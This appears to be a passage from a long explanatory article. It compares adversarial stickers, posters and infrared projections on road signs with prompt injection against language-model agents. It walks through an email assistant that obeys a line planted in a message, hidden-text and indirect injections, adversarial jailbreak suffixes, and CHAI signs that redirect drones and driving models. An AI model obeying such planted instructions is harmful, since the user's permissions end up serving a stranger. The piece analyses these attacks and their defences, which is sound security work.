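The formula also suggests a problem with the rooftop test. A car at 5 mph has six times as long to detect and store a sign as a car at 30 mph. If memory did protect the cars on the roof, it would protect them less at normal road speeds, and hiding attacks might succeed more often.

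### Whether the car runs the stop sign

A missing dashboard icon does not mean that the car would break a traffic law. In 2023, before the rooftop tests, Wang, Luo and colleagues published *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, which tested whether hiding attacks would make an automated car drive through a stop sign. They recorded how detectors responded to printed attacks in the real world and fed those responses into a driving simulator. The simulated car also had the later steps, including tracking and braking.

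The earlier attacks caused no stop-sign violations at 25, 30 or 35 mph, which are common speed limits on roads with stop signs. At the component level, their success rates ranged from 5.2% to 71.2%, so an attack could fool the detector most of the time without causing a violation.

The researchers traced this to two faults in the attacks' design. The earlier teams had trained their patterns on signs of many apparent sizes, but not in the proportions of a real approach, in which a sign looks small for a long time and then grows quickly. They had also ignored the car's braking. Whether a car can stop is decided on a particular stretch of road, which depends on the car's speed, brakes and tracking software. A pattern that works only outside that stretch doesn't affect whether the car stops.

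When the team redesigned the attacks around these two facts, the violation rate rose by around 70%. Robust Physical Perturbations went from causing no violations at 25 mph to causing one in every run, while its component-level success rose only from 71.2% to 87.8%. A redesigned version of FTE caused violations in 10% of runs at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph and 100% at 35 mph. The earlier failures were therefore less reassuring than they seemed, because attackers had been optimising for the wrong thing. However, these violations took place in a simulator, and the attacks were designed for detectors that the researchers could inspect.

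### Inventing a sign instead

If memory makes it easier to create false signs than to hide real ones, a sensible attacker will put up something new and leave the stop sign alone. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Ma, Wang and colleagues did this with a text-to-image model, which generates pictures from written descriptions. Their method, DiffSign, adjusts the generated picture until a detector reads it as a chosen sign. It also steers the picture away from features that people would recognise, such as the word "STOP". Without this steering, the attack still fooled detectors, but the word often appeared in the picture.

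The result can look like a logo or street art, and an attacker could put it on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van. When Ma and colleagues showed pictures to 121 people, only 21% thought DiffSign's pictures contained a real sign, compared with 90% for ordinary signs. But only 41% thought DiffSign's pictures were likely to appear in daily life, which makes the disguise less convincing.

The researchers printed the pictures as posters 60 centimetres square and drove two production cars past them on a sunny afternoon. One car's poster imitated a 5 km/h speed limit sign, and the other's imitated a "children crossing" sign. A person in the back seat watched the displays. The false sign appeared 97% of the time over ten runs in each arrangement, with the poster in front of the car or off to the side. The researchers cleared the cars' sign memory between runs so that a false sign from one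 run could not carry over to the next.

This is far better for the attacker than the 6.67% for hiding, and the difference is in the direction the formula predicts. The comparison does not isolate the effect of memory, though, because DiffSign is also a newer attack and the cars were not necessarily the same. The test also did not measure braking, which Ma and colleagues examined only in simulation. There, a false stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs, while three earlier attacks produced no stops. One false detection may be enough to fill the memory, but it has to come early enough to affect the driving. The detector found DiffSign's picture from as far as 30 metres away but one of the earlier patterns from only about 15, which left the car too little time to react.

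### Light that people cannot see

Other researchers have tried to improve the hiding and misreading attacks themselves. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues replaced the sticker with a projection in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, presented at a security conference in February 2026. They printed a pattern on transparent film, put the film in front of an infrared torch and pointed the torch at the sign. Many car cameras respond to near-infrared light, which people cannot see. The equipment cost less than $50, and the device is small enough to hide behind a bush.

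The team drove past the signs with a camera mounted at the rear-view mirror. At 30 km/h, the attacks succeeded in 84% to 98% of frames, depending on the goal. They caused stop signs to be misread as speed limits in 84.5% of frames and hid signs from a detector in 85.7%. These rates hold over most of the approach, so Zimmer and colleagues argue that checking for consistency between frames would do little to stop the attack. However, the detector still found the hidden signs in about 14% of frames, which a system that remembers earlier detections could use.

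Daylight is a serious obstacle to the attack. The researchers ran the physical tests indoors under video lamps, at about 1,000 lux, while the car-park roof in the 2024 study had at least 25,000. In digital simulations, the attack made one classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign 76% of the time at 10 lux, but only about 1% of the time at 5,000. Hiding the sign from one detector still worked 85% of the time at 5,000 lux. The attack looks most practical at night, at dusk or in deep shade. Zimmer and colleagues tested openly available models with their own camera, which had no infrared filter. They told Tesla, Mercedes and Mobileye about the problem but did not test those companies' systems.

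An infrared filter over the lens would block the projection, but it costs money and makes the camera worse in the dark. The team instead proposed software that counts the separate shapes on a sign, because the projected pattern adds many edges. This cut the attack's success rate to about 2% with a stationary camera. The rate was still 25.3% from a moving car, partly because distant signs are too small to divide into shapes reliably.

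### Maps, other sensors and new signs

A car can check its camera against a map. A stop sign recorded on the map stays there even if someone puts a sticker on the real sign, and if the mapped limit is 80 km/h, the car should flag a poster that reads "5" as suspect. But maps are often out of date and may omit new roads and construction sites. The car also needs a rule for when the map and camera disagree. Zimmer and colleagues expect that a car will probably brake if its camera reads 20 km/h where the map gives 80, which may be what the attacker wants. If the car always followed the map, it would ignore genuine temporary limits.

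Few consumer cars seem to have this protection. Wang and colleagues checked the websites and manuals of 13 brands that offer sign reading and found only the camera mentioned for 12 of them, including all the brands they tested. A map could not have helped in the rooftop tests anyway, because the researchers had put up the signs themselves.

Additional sensors have a similar limit. A sensor that measures distance can confirm that a flat, eight-sided plate stands beside the road, which helps when the camera fails to detect a stop sign. It helps much less in telling a 30 from an 80, because the signs differ in their paint. A second camera would record the same sticker, although one with an infrared filter would not record the projected pattern.

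Manufacturers could also require a longer run of detections before the car stores a sign in memory. This would make false signs harder to create, but it would also make real signs easier to hide, because the car would have fewer chances to store them. The best length depends on which mistake is worse. At a busy crossing, missing a real stop sign is probably worse than storing a false one, but on a motorway a false sign may be worse.

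*Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design* (Shua, David and Sharif, 2024) proposes changing the signs. Adversarial training uses attacked images to find the model that does best against the worst permitted attack. Shua and colleagues search for the best sign designs at the same time. For each type of sign, they try alternative symbols, train a classifier on each and keep the symbol that best withstands attack. They then adjust the symbols' colours to reduce the classifier's errors. They keep the signs' outer shapes because drivers recognise a triangle as a warning.

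Combined with adversarial training, the new designs gave up to 25.18% higher accuracy under attack than the best existing methods, and also improved accuracy on untouched signs. People recognised one set of designs as well as the standard signs and the other slightly less well. The work used only seven symbols and computer-generated images, so it shows that a sign's design affects how easily it can be attacked, but gives little evidence about how any car would behave. Each set of designs protects against only one kind of attack, either faint changes over the whole image or a small visible patch. To get the benefit, a government would have to replace its road signs, and manufacturers would have to retrain their systems to read the new ones.

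### With a driver and without one

Wang and colleagues judged success by what four consumer cars displayed to their drivers, and did not measure whether any car failed to stop. UC Irvine's announcement of the rooftop results (2025) made the broader claim that stickers can confuse "self-driving vehicles".

In a driver-assistance car, a stop sign hidden from the system causes a violation only if the driver misses it too. An attentive driver can still read the sign and will usually stop, though drivers who have come to rely on the system may be less attentive. False signs are a bigger problem if the car adjusts its own speed to the signs it reads. A driver can ignore a 5 km/h limit on a display, but the car may brake for it before the driver can intervene, even with another car close behind.

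When a driverless taxi misreads a sign, the error goes to the planner, and nobody on board is responsible for catching it. Any correction has to come from maps, other sensors or the planner's own rules. A successful attack is therefore more dangerous in a driverless taxi than in a car with a driver. But a taxi that checks its camera against a detailed map and other sensors could also be harder to fool than a family car that has only a camera. UC Irvine's announcement cites Waymo's 150,000 driverless rides a week, a figure from early 2025, as a reason to take the problem seriously, but the researchers did not test any driverless taxis.

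The success rates in the tests on production cars also don't show how often strangers have tried such attacks on public roads, because researchers made the signs, chose the sites and drove the cars. The materials are easy to get. Ningfei Wang, who led the rooftop study, says an attacker needs free software, a computer with a graphics card and a colour printer. Finding a pattern that works on a particular car is harder, as the 28 failed combinations suggest, and an attacker who puts up a sticker cannot choose which cars will pass it.

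## Prompt injection, or text that is obeyed when it should only be read

The attacks on road signs make a model mislabel what a camera records. In prompt injection, an outsider puts instructions in the text a language model reads, and the model carries them out.

Riley Goodside posted several early examples of prompt injection on Twitter in September 2022. In one, he asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, to translate a passage into French. The passage contained an instruction to ignore that request and output a joke instead, and GPT-3 output the joke. Goodside then warned GPT-3 that the passage might contain tricks and told it to translate the passage anyway, but it output the joke again.

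The software developer Simon Willison (2022) named the technique in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He explained that it mattered because people were already building software on GPT-3 by joining a fixed instruction to whatever the customer typed, so a customer who typed an instruction was adding to the developer's prompt. Four days later, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, he wrote that he knew how to beat many other kinds of attack but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection".

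### One sequence, several authors

The software around a chat model now inserts a marker before each part of a prompt to show whether it comes from the operator, the user, the model itself or a tool. These markers are tokens in the same sequence as the text they label. A marker affects the model's scores for the next token, as any other token does, but it can't stop the text after it from affecting those scores too.

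Only the model's training makes it respect the labels, so training determines whether it follows instructions in a fetched web page. Developers train models to give priority to instructions from the operator and the user over text from tools. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), other training data teach some of the same habit by accident, because the responses in them almost always comply with the system prompt. This habit becomes a risk if the surrounding software mislabels a piece of text, because the model will tend to give that text authority it shouldn't have.

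*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao et al., 2024) compares this to a computer that runs every instruction in kernel mode, which gives full access to the machine. Real computers restrict ordinary programs, and a program can't get at protected files by rewording its request.

With a language model, wording matters a great deal. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how models internally represent the source of a text. They put the same passages of web text inside each of five labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal numbers. Because the passages were identical under every label, the classifier could learn only the effect of the labels.

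They then applied the classifier to a conversation about gardening, using an open model called gpt-oss-20b. The conversation included the model's reasoning, the text it generates before answering. With the correct labels, the classifier put the average probability that this text was the model's reasoning at 85%. The figure was 83% when the researchers removed all the labels and 85% when they labelled the entire conversation as the user's words, so the style of the text had outweighed its label.

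The same measurements predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the model was least confused about the source of the planted text and 70% of the time when it was most confused. That is only a correlation, but Ye and colleagues also tested the effect more directly. When they reworded planted text to remove the style it imitated but kept its argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

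### An email assistant, step by step

Suppose an assistant has one tool for reading email and another for sending it. Its system prompt contains an instruction to help with the user's mail, and the user asks for a summary of the latest message.

1. The model outputs a call to the reading tool. The software runs the tool and adds the message to the sequence, with a label showing that it came from a tool.
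2. The message is from Bob, who suggests meeting at ten. It also has a line addressed to any AI assistant, asking it to email Bob a pancake recipe.
3. The model scores possible next tokens using the system prompt, the user's request and Bob's message together. Some of the likely tokens begin a summary, and others begin a call to the sending tool. Training to follow instructions favours the call, while training to respect the labels favours the summary.
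4. If the call wins, the model outputs the name of the sending tool, Bob's address and a recipe. The assistant has permission to send email, so the software runs the tool.
5. The software adds a confirmation to the sequence, and the model goes on to write the summary. If the summary leaves out the recipe, the user may never learn about it.

Bob needed only the address, not the user's password. The assistant used its own permission on his behalf, which makes it a confused deputy. A recipe is harmless, but the steps would be the same for a damaging request. In the version that Wallace and colleagues describe, the planted line is a request for every email in the inbox.

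### How the text gets in

Goodside's example was a direct injection. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker was the user. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect injection, in which the attacker is someone else, and demonstrated it on real systems, including Microsoft's Bing Chat.

An attacker can put instructions on a web page or in a public code repository, perhaps push the page up the search rankings, and wait for a model to retrieve them. Email is quicker because the attacker can send the instructions straight to the victim's assistant. An attacker's website can also add instructions to text that users copy from it, and they may paste the result into a chatbot without rereading it.

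The instructions can also be invisible to people. Bing Chat could read the page open in the user's browser, and Greshake and colleagues found that text on that page could control the chatbot even if the user couldn't see the text. For models that accept images, they built an example with the instructions in an image. In another variant, the attacker plants a short instruction to fetch a longer one from elsewhere, so the first page contains little that looks suspicious.

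Hidden text remained a problem for newer products. After OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, security researchers showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc could change what the browser's agent did (Fortune, 2025). But attackers don't always need to hide their text. Bob's line was in plain view, and the user had asked for a summary to avoid reading the message.

### Jailbreaks and lies

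Many people use "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking, as Willison (2024) complained. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* (maxime.sh) quotes his test, under which an attack is prompt injection only if an application has joined untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt. A jailbreak targets the safety rules built into the model, so it can work even when there is no developer's prompt.

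Official definitions of prompt injection vary. According to Pillar Security, two widely used catalogues of security threats, OWASP's list for language models and MITRE ATLAS, classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines the term more narrowly, as the work of a third party, which excludes direct injection.

In *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) distinguish attacks more usefully, by what has gone wrong. In an indirect injection, the command comes from a source with no authority to give it. In a direct injection, the user has some authority, but the request conflicts with the operator's rules. A jailbreak is a request for something the system should refuse to do for anyone. Checking where a command came from can therefore stop an indirect injection, but not the other two.

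Persuasion with false facts is harder to separate from injection, because attackers combine them. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving away access or information. One example from 2025 looked like a routine email about a company restructuring. It asked the reader's assistant to submit an employee's details to a supposed compliance system, and falsely stated that the assistant was fully authorized to do so. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time with one user request.

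That email contained an order and a lie that made the order look legitimate. OpenAI says that detecting such a message is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. The Decoder calls OpenAI's comparison with scams misleading, and it does leave out a difference. Someone fooled by a con artist still knows which words were the con artist's, but the findings of Ye and colleagues suggest that a language model may not reliably represent which words came from whom.

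### Why databases have a cure

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a database attack that dates from the 1990s. SQL is a language for giving commands to a database. A careless website might build a command by joining the text "find the user named" to whatever a visitor types in a box. If the visitor types a name followed by the right punctuation and a command to delete the table, the database runs both commands.

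Parameterised queries prevent this. The developer writes the command with a placeholder where the name should go and passes the name to the database separately:

select * from users where username = ?

The database fills the placeholder with the visitor's text and treats all of it as a name. If a visitor types a command to delete the table, the database just searches for a user whose name is that command. This protection works however clever the visitor is, because it doesn't depend on judging the text.

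In 2022, Willison hoped that developers of language models would add something similar, with one input for instructions and another for data. One version of GPT-3 already had two such inputs, but attackers could still inject instructions through the data. Goodside tried putting the untrusted text in quotation marks, following the strict rules of a data format, but another programmer, Brian Mastenbrook, found a way around it. A language model has only learned how quotations usually work, whereas a database follows exact rules for where they end. By April 2023, Willison thought the two-input solution was extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how language models were designed at the time.

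The UK's National Cyber Security Centre took the same view in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, writes that a language model doesn't distinguish between data and instructions because "there is only ever 'next token'". Training a model to prioritise instructions, or marking some text as data, adds the distinction to a technology that doesn't have it. He concludes that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may never be fully preventable, and that developers should treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and restrict what it can do.

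He is judging current models and does not claim to have proved that no future design could separate the two. But OpenAI, which has good reason to want a fix, also said in December 2025 that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully "solved", according to Fortune. David C fears that prompt injection will follow the same course as SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on databases and few had protected them.

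### Three hard cases

Suppose a customer tells a car dealer's chatbot that she can pay no more than $9,000 and asks for free floor mats. She is trying to influence the bot, but the dealer put it there to deal with customers, so this is not prompt injection even if she gets a very good price. If she tells the bot that its instructions no longer apply and it must sell her a car for $1, and it agrees, that is prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues make a similar distinction between instructions that fit the operator's purpose and those that don't. The distinction depends on how clear the operator's intent is, so a dealer who never set a minimum price will find it hard to say exactly when the haggling became an attack.

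The second case is a web page that contains false information but no commands. A seller's page might falsely claim that a rival has recalled its kettle, and a shopping assistant might then recommend a different one. This is better called misinformation than prompt injection, because the assistant hasn't obeyed anybody, and a person who believed the page would make the same mistake. The rival may still lose sales, and a defence that looks only for planted commands will miss the page.

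In the third case, the user wants the model to follow instructions that someone else wrote in a document. She might ask an agent to install a program by following its manual, or to do the tasks in her manager's email. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) concludes that no message is inherently an instruction or data, because the same email can be either, depending on the context.

The text alone can't settle such cases. A researcher on Siu and colleagues' team went through all 45 attack tasks in two standard test collections and, for each one, thought of a plausible situation in which a real user would want the action. For example, sending someone's passport and bank details to an outside address is an attack if the request comes from a web page, but it could be routine if the user has hired an agency to apply for a visa. One person's judgment of what is plausible is a weak test, and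 some of the situations must be rare. Even so, a filter that blocks actions because they sound dangerous will block some honest requests.

### The case against separating data from instructions

Many defences try to make a model treat outside text purely as data. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that this is the wrong goal. In their example, an email asks for a travel refund and says that the department head has approved it. The assistant needs to know whether the department head really approved the refund, not whether the email contains an instruction. If it ignores everything the email says, it will also ignore genuine approvals.

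Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian propose judging an action by contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. The theory describes each flow by its sender, its receiver, the person it concerns, the type of information, and the condition that permits it. They describe an agent's actions by the same five parts. In the refund example, the condition is the department head's approval. An attacker can lie about any of the five, and the action will look appropriate if the agent believes the lie.

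This leads to a trade-off. Suppose that a genuine email and a forged one look identical to the assistant, and that it pays the refund with probability *a* when it receives such an email. Then

forged requests paid: a

genuine requests refused: 1 − a

When an assistant can't tell forged requests from genuine ones, the fraction of forgeries it obeys and the fraction of genuine requests it refuses always add up to 1. If it stops 95% of the forgeries, it also refuses 95% of the genuine requests, and training can't reduce both errors. To reduce both, it needs more evidence, for instance from asking the department head. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their proof doesn't show that indistinguishable cases will always exist, because that depends on what the agent can check.

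A human clerk who had only the email to go on would face the same trade-off. This is a strong argument against letting an assistant pay refunds on the basis of an email, but it doesn't show that separating data from instructions is useless.

Their experiments also support the argument less than a reader might conclude from the headline numbers. In one test, the user asked an email assistant only for a summary, so it should not have replied to any messages. Some messages falsely claimed that company policy had authorized it to reply, while others merely said that an automated reply would be fine. Llama 3.3, an open model, replied to 54.0% of the first group and 49.8% of the second. A version trained to resist injection replied more often, to 88.2% and 85.1%. The false claim of authority made little difference in either model. A model that treated the emails purely as data would have passed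 the test, so the result is evidence that this training failed to separate instructions from data, not that separating them was the wrong aim.

The same applies to their most successful attack, which used another model to rewrite emails over many attempts. The attack made the assistant send an unauthorized email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. Most often, the attacking model invented an earlier message from the user and quoted it in the email. The assistant treated the quotation as the user's own instruction, a mistake that reliable tracking of sources would have prevented.

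Another experiment supports them better. A colleague's email contained two requests. The user had authorized one but hadn't approved the other, which was to write to somebody outside the organisation. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65 of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6. Both requests came from the same trusted colleague, so the model could not use the source to decide which one to carry out. When the user stated explicitly that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to zero for two of the models and to 12% for GPT-5.2.

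### Training models to rank their sources

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI instead taught a model whom to obey when instructions conflict. They ranked the operator first, then the user, then text from tools. They trained the model to follow lower-ranked instructions that were consistent with higher-ranked ones, and to respond as if it had never read the rest. The resulting model resisted attacks much better, including some types absent from its training, but it also refused some harmless requests.

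Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, separate the model's provider from the developer who builds on it, which gives four ranks, and state the rule formally. Start with all possible responses, *B₀*, and go through the sources from highest to lowest. If *Cᵢ* is the set of responses that satisfy source *i*, then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any responses are in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

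The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it doesn't conflict with a higher-ranked one. If the user asks for English and a web page contains an instruction to use French, the model should ignore that instruction.

Taken literally, this rule would let Bob have his recipe, because summarising the email doesn't conflict with sending the recipe. To exclude the recipe, the model must understand that a request for a summary means only a summary. Wallace and colleagues dealt with this by treating every instruction found during browsing or tool use as one to ignore. That would protect the user from Bob, but it would also stop the agent from following the manual or the manager's email. They acknowledge that a model that never followed lower-ranked instructions would be much less useful.

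Training can improve the ranking. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini against a second model that kept inventing new attacks. Its average score on 16 robustness tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, though people liked its answers slightly less. But the researchers chose training tasks that a short program could grade, such as keeping a PIN secret, and left out ambiguous ones. The gains are therefore weak evidence that a model can judge a claim like the one in the refund email.

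Other researchers have added more ranks. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five, which gives ten pairs of sources that could conflict. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) allows any number of ranks and lets instructions within one message have different ranks, which could help with the colleague's two requests. Somebody still has to assign the ranks correctly. Current models' behavior also changes with the numbers used for the ranks, even when the order stays the same, so they haven't fully learned the rule.

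The dispute matters less for simple tasks, where Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that separating data from instructions is justified. If a user asks for a summary of an email, she gives its author no authority, and a model that ranked its sources perfectly would need no other information. But when she tells an agent to deal with her inbox, she gives some authority to everyone who writes to her, without saying how much. According to The Decoder, OpenAI advises against such broad requests and recommends giving agents explicit instructions.

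## How far the comparison between stickers and prompt injection holds

A language model that obeys a stranger's email and a classifier that misreads a stickered stop sign both fail because of something a stranger made. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) puts the two in one family and treats prompt injection as the text counterpart of adversarial images, although it uses the term mostly for jailbreaks. The comparison would be valuable if it held, because research on adversarial images had a head start of about nine years. Set out as an argument, it goes like this:

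- Both attacks enter through a channel that is open to strangers.
- Both are cheap.
- Both exploit a difference between how a model and a person treat the same input.
- One successful attack can work on many copies of a model.
- Patches against known attacks fail against new ones.
- So the lessons of sticker research carry over to prompt injection.

The premise about models and people needs the most care, because it is true of the two attacks in different senses.

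### The open channel and what it costs to use

A sign reader and an email assistant both have to accept input that strangers can influence. Strangers can reach every road sign, and an assistant that read no mail from strangers would miss much of the inbox.

But prompt injection has a much longer reach than stickers. Somebody has to go to the roadside to put up a sticker, perhaps in front of witnesses, whereas an attacker can email a prompt injection to a chosen victim on another continent, and to ten thousand others in the same minute. *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (2026), which covers attacks on the text that describes a robot's surroundings, notes that this text has to stay consistent with physical objects and their positions, while web pages and documents usually don't. A car can check a suspicious sign against a map or a second sensor, but an assistant often has nothing to check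 a web page against.

In both kinds of attack, the attacker has to find an input that works and then deliver it. A sticker costs little to print, but most of the published attacks failed on commercial cars. Prompt injection once took almost no effort to devise or deliver, since Goodside needed only a sentence. Finding text that works on a well-trained model now takes more effort. Kurakin and colleagues used sixteen cooperating AI agents, which could make up to 320 attempts per scenario between them. That is still not a large expense for a criminal with a valuable target, and delivery remains almost free.

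### A driver at the sign and a clerk with a letter

A driver comes to a stop sign with black and white strips stuck on it. She sees the strips, but still reads "STOP" and stops. If her car's classifier classifies the sign as "speed limit 45", anyone else on the road would agree with her that the sign says "STOP".

Suppose a clerk opens a letter telling him to ignore his employer and mail the customer files to an address at the bottom. He understands the letter but doesn't send the files, because it comes from a stranger, who can't gain authority over him by claiming it. A language model that sends the files may have understood the letter just as well, but it wrongly treats the stranger's instructions as having authority.

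The premise holds in both cases, but stickers cause a failure of perception, while prompt injection causes misplaced obedience. A classifier that recognized signs exactly as people do would be immune to the stickers, but a model that interpreted text exactly as people do would still need to keep track of who wrote it. The sign also has the same correct label no matter who put the stickers on it. The right response to injected text depends on its source, because the same words from the model's user would be an instruction it should carry out.

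A small change to the letter removes the difference between the clerk and the model. Suppose the letter comes on head-office paper and explains that the customer files are moving to a new archive. Plenty of clerks would post the files, and fraudsters make a living from letters like this. OpenAI described the same sort of attack in an email about a company restructuring. The email would be an injection if a model obeyed it, but it doesn't depend on any difference between models and people.

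If someone puts a convincing fake detour sign at a junction, human drivers will follow it as well as automated cars. Drivers obey signs put up by people they have never met because the signs look official. Laws against false signs protect them, as do the road crews who remove such signs and their own sense of when an instruction doesn't fit the situation, such as a 5 km/h limit on an empty motorway. Better eyesight would not protect them from a good forgery. The problem of telling whether an instruction has real authority therefore affects camera systems that act on signs as well as systems that read text in a chat window.

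### One wrong label or a new goal

LISA-CNN, the small classifier from the stop-sign experiments, can output 17 labels. An attacker with complete control over it can choose among 16 wrong labels, so the worst result is the car's most harmful response to any of them.

A language model has no such short list of possible outputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it has 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, possible outputs of just twenty tokens. Nearly all of them are nonsense, but the rest include a great many commands that an agent's tools will accept. An injection can therefore give the agent a new goal, such as finding the invoices in an inbox and forwarding them, and the agent will use its ordinary skill at searching and writing to reach it, whereas a sticker can't turn a car's abilities to a new goal.

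Language models are also meant to follow written instructions, whereas nobody wants a classifier to read black strips as "speed limit 45". A defence that removed only that misreading would take away nothing useful. Real defences often make the classifier less accurate, but that is a fault of the methods. A language model that didn't follow written instructions would be useless as a product, so the developer has to keep that behaviour and control whose instructions the model follows.

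### The apple labelled "iPod"

Some attacks combine features of stickers and prompt injection. An early one targeted CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned from pictures paired with text and classifies a picture by finding the label that fits it best. According to the credits in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that it was learning to read, and he then suggested attacking it with written words.

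The attack worked with a handwritten note. CLIP classified an apple with the word "iPod" on it as an iPod, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* also includes a picture of a meerkat with "iPod" printed over it eight times, for which CLIP gave "iPod" a score of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. The researchers compared the method with adversarial patches, but said it needs "no more technology than pen and paper", in a passage that TechTheLead quotes.

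The note works like a sticker in that it changes one label and contains no instructions. But a person also reads the note as "iPod", and knows that writing the word on an apple doesn't make it one. CLIP's error is closer to a clerk believing the wrong letter than to a classifier being confused by strips. The error is also more forgivable than it looks, because CLIP had learned to match pictures with text, and anyone captioning that photograph would probably mention the iPod note.

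Learning to read did not remove CLIP's older weakness to small pixel changes. In *Pixels still beat text*, Stanislav Fort attacked CLIP with handwritten labels and with pixel changes that followed the gradient. He found it very easy to change CLIP's answer with the pixel changes while leaving the picture looking much the same. A model that can read may therefore be open to both kinds of attack.

OpenAI considered the written-label attack a peculiarity of CLIP, according to The Decoder. Later research found the same weakness in many other models that combine vision and language.

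### Strings that mean nothing to a person

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, produced the reverse combination, which is text that works like a sticker. They took requests that chatbots normally refuse and added a suffix, a string of tokens that makes no sense to a person. A computer searched for the suffix *s* that made this loss as small as possible:

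−log p(agreeing opening | request + s)

Here *p* is the probability that the model's answer begins by agreeing to help. The researchers targeted only the opening words because a model that starts by agreeing will usually go on to comply.

Tokens are discrete, so the search can't simply follow the gradient in small steps, as it can with pixel values. Instead, the method uses the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would reduce the loss most at each position in the suffix. It picks a batch of these replacements at random, runs the model on each, keeps the one with the lowest loss, and repeats. To find a suffix that works widely, the researchers added up the loss over several requests and several open models.

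The attack produced 99 of 100 harmful behaviours in Vicuna, an open model whose parameters the researchers could use. They then tried suffixes developed on open models against commercial chatbots whose parameters they couldn't access. The success rate was as high as 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% for Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% for Claude. Zou and colleagues suggest that the attack worked so often on the GPT models because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. If so, the 84% reflects transfer between related models, and attacks may transfer much less well between unrelated ones.

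These attacks were jailbreaks, but other researchers have used similar searches to make injections. Those injections are the best case for the comparison with stickers, because the method is nearly the same and the result is meaningless to a person. They also seem to be becoming less effective against larger and newer models, though someone may still invent a better search. Kurakin and colleagues found that their strongest attacking model succeeded because it was better at making the unwanted action look like a necessary step in the user's task and at rewording its text to avoid suspicion. Con artists use both skills, which have little to do with finding a pattern of pixels.

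### Signs with readable commands

A vision-language model takes in pictures and text together and answers in text. Some experimental robots and drones use one to decide what to do next, so an attacker can give the model instructions by holding up a sign. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for designing such signs.

An attacking language model proposes short phrases. The researchers put each phrase on a plain sign in several pictures, query the target model, and return the results to the attacking model so it can improve its next suggestion. A second search then tries combinations of phrase, letter colour and background colour, and concentrates on those that work in the most pictures. The attacker must know the target model's system prompt and be able to query the model, but doesn't need access to its internals.

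The study's best-known result comes from a flight simulator, in which a drone had to make an emergency landing on one of two roofs, one clear and the other strewn with debris. The drone always chose the clear roof until the researchers put a sign reading "Safe to land" on the other one. It then landed in the debris in 92% of runs.

Another widely reported figure, 81.8%, comes from a test of DriveLM, a research system for automated driving, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as its model. The researchers digitally inserted signs into recorded street pictures and counted how often the model chose the attacker's action, such as turning left while people were crossing. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* reported that the system "ignored pedestrians" in 81.8% of cases, which makes the test sound more like driving than it was, since no car moved. The researchers tried printed signs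 only with a small robot car, with another robot in front of it as an obstacle.

The table gives the share of pictures in which each model chose the attacker's action. The researchers did not use the pictures in the first three rows to design the signs. InternVL is a smaller, openly available model.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
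| Drone choosing a roof | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| DriveLM choosing an action | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Drone looking for a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Robot car, printed sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, printed sign beside the obstacle | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL often made the dangerous choice with no sign in view, so the attack caused only some of its failures. With GPT-4o, the sign caused nearly all of them.

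Burbano and colleagues call all of this prompt injection, but the signs worked in different ways. "Safe to land" was a false statement. In the search for a police car, the words "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" on a civilian car were a false label, much like the note on the apple. The robot car's sign, "PROCEED ONWARD", was a command, but GPT-4o seems to have used it as evidence about the road. Its explanation mentioned that moving forward could cause a collision, then cited the sign as a reason to think it was safe. The 92% result is therefore better evidence that a sign will override a model's own view of the roof than that a model will follow a stranger's commands.

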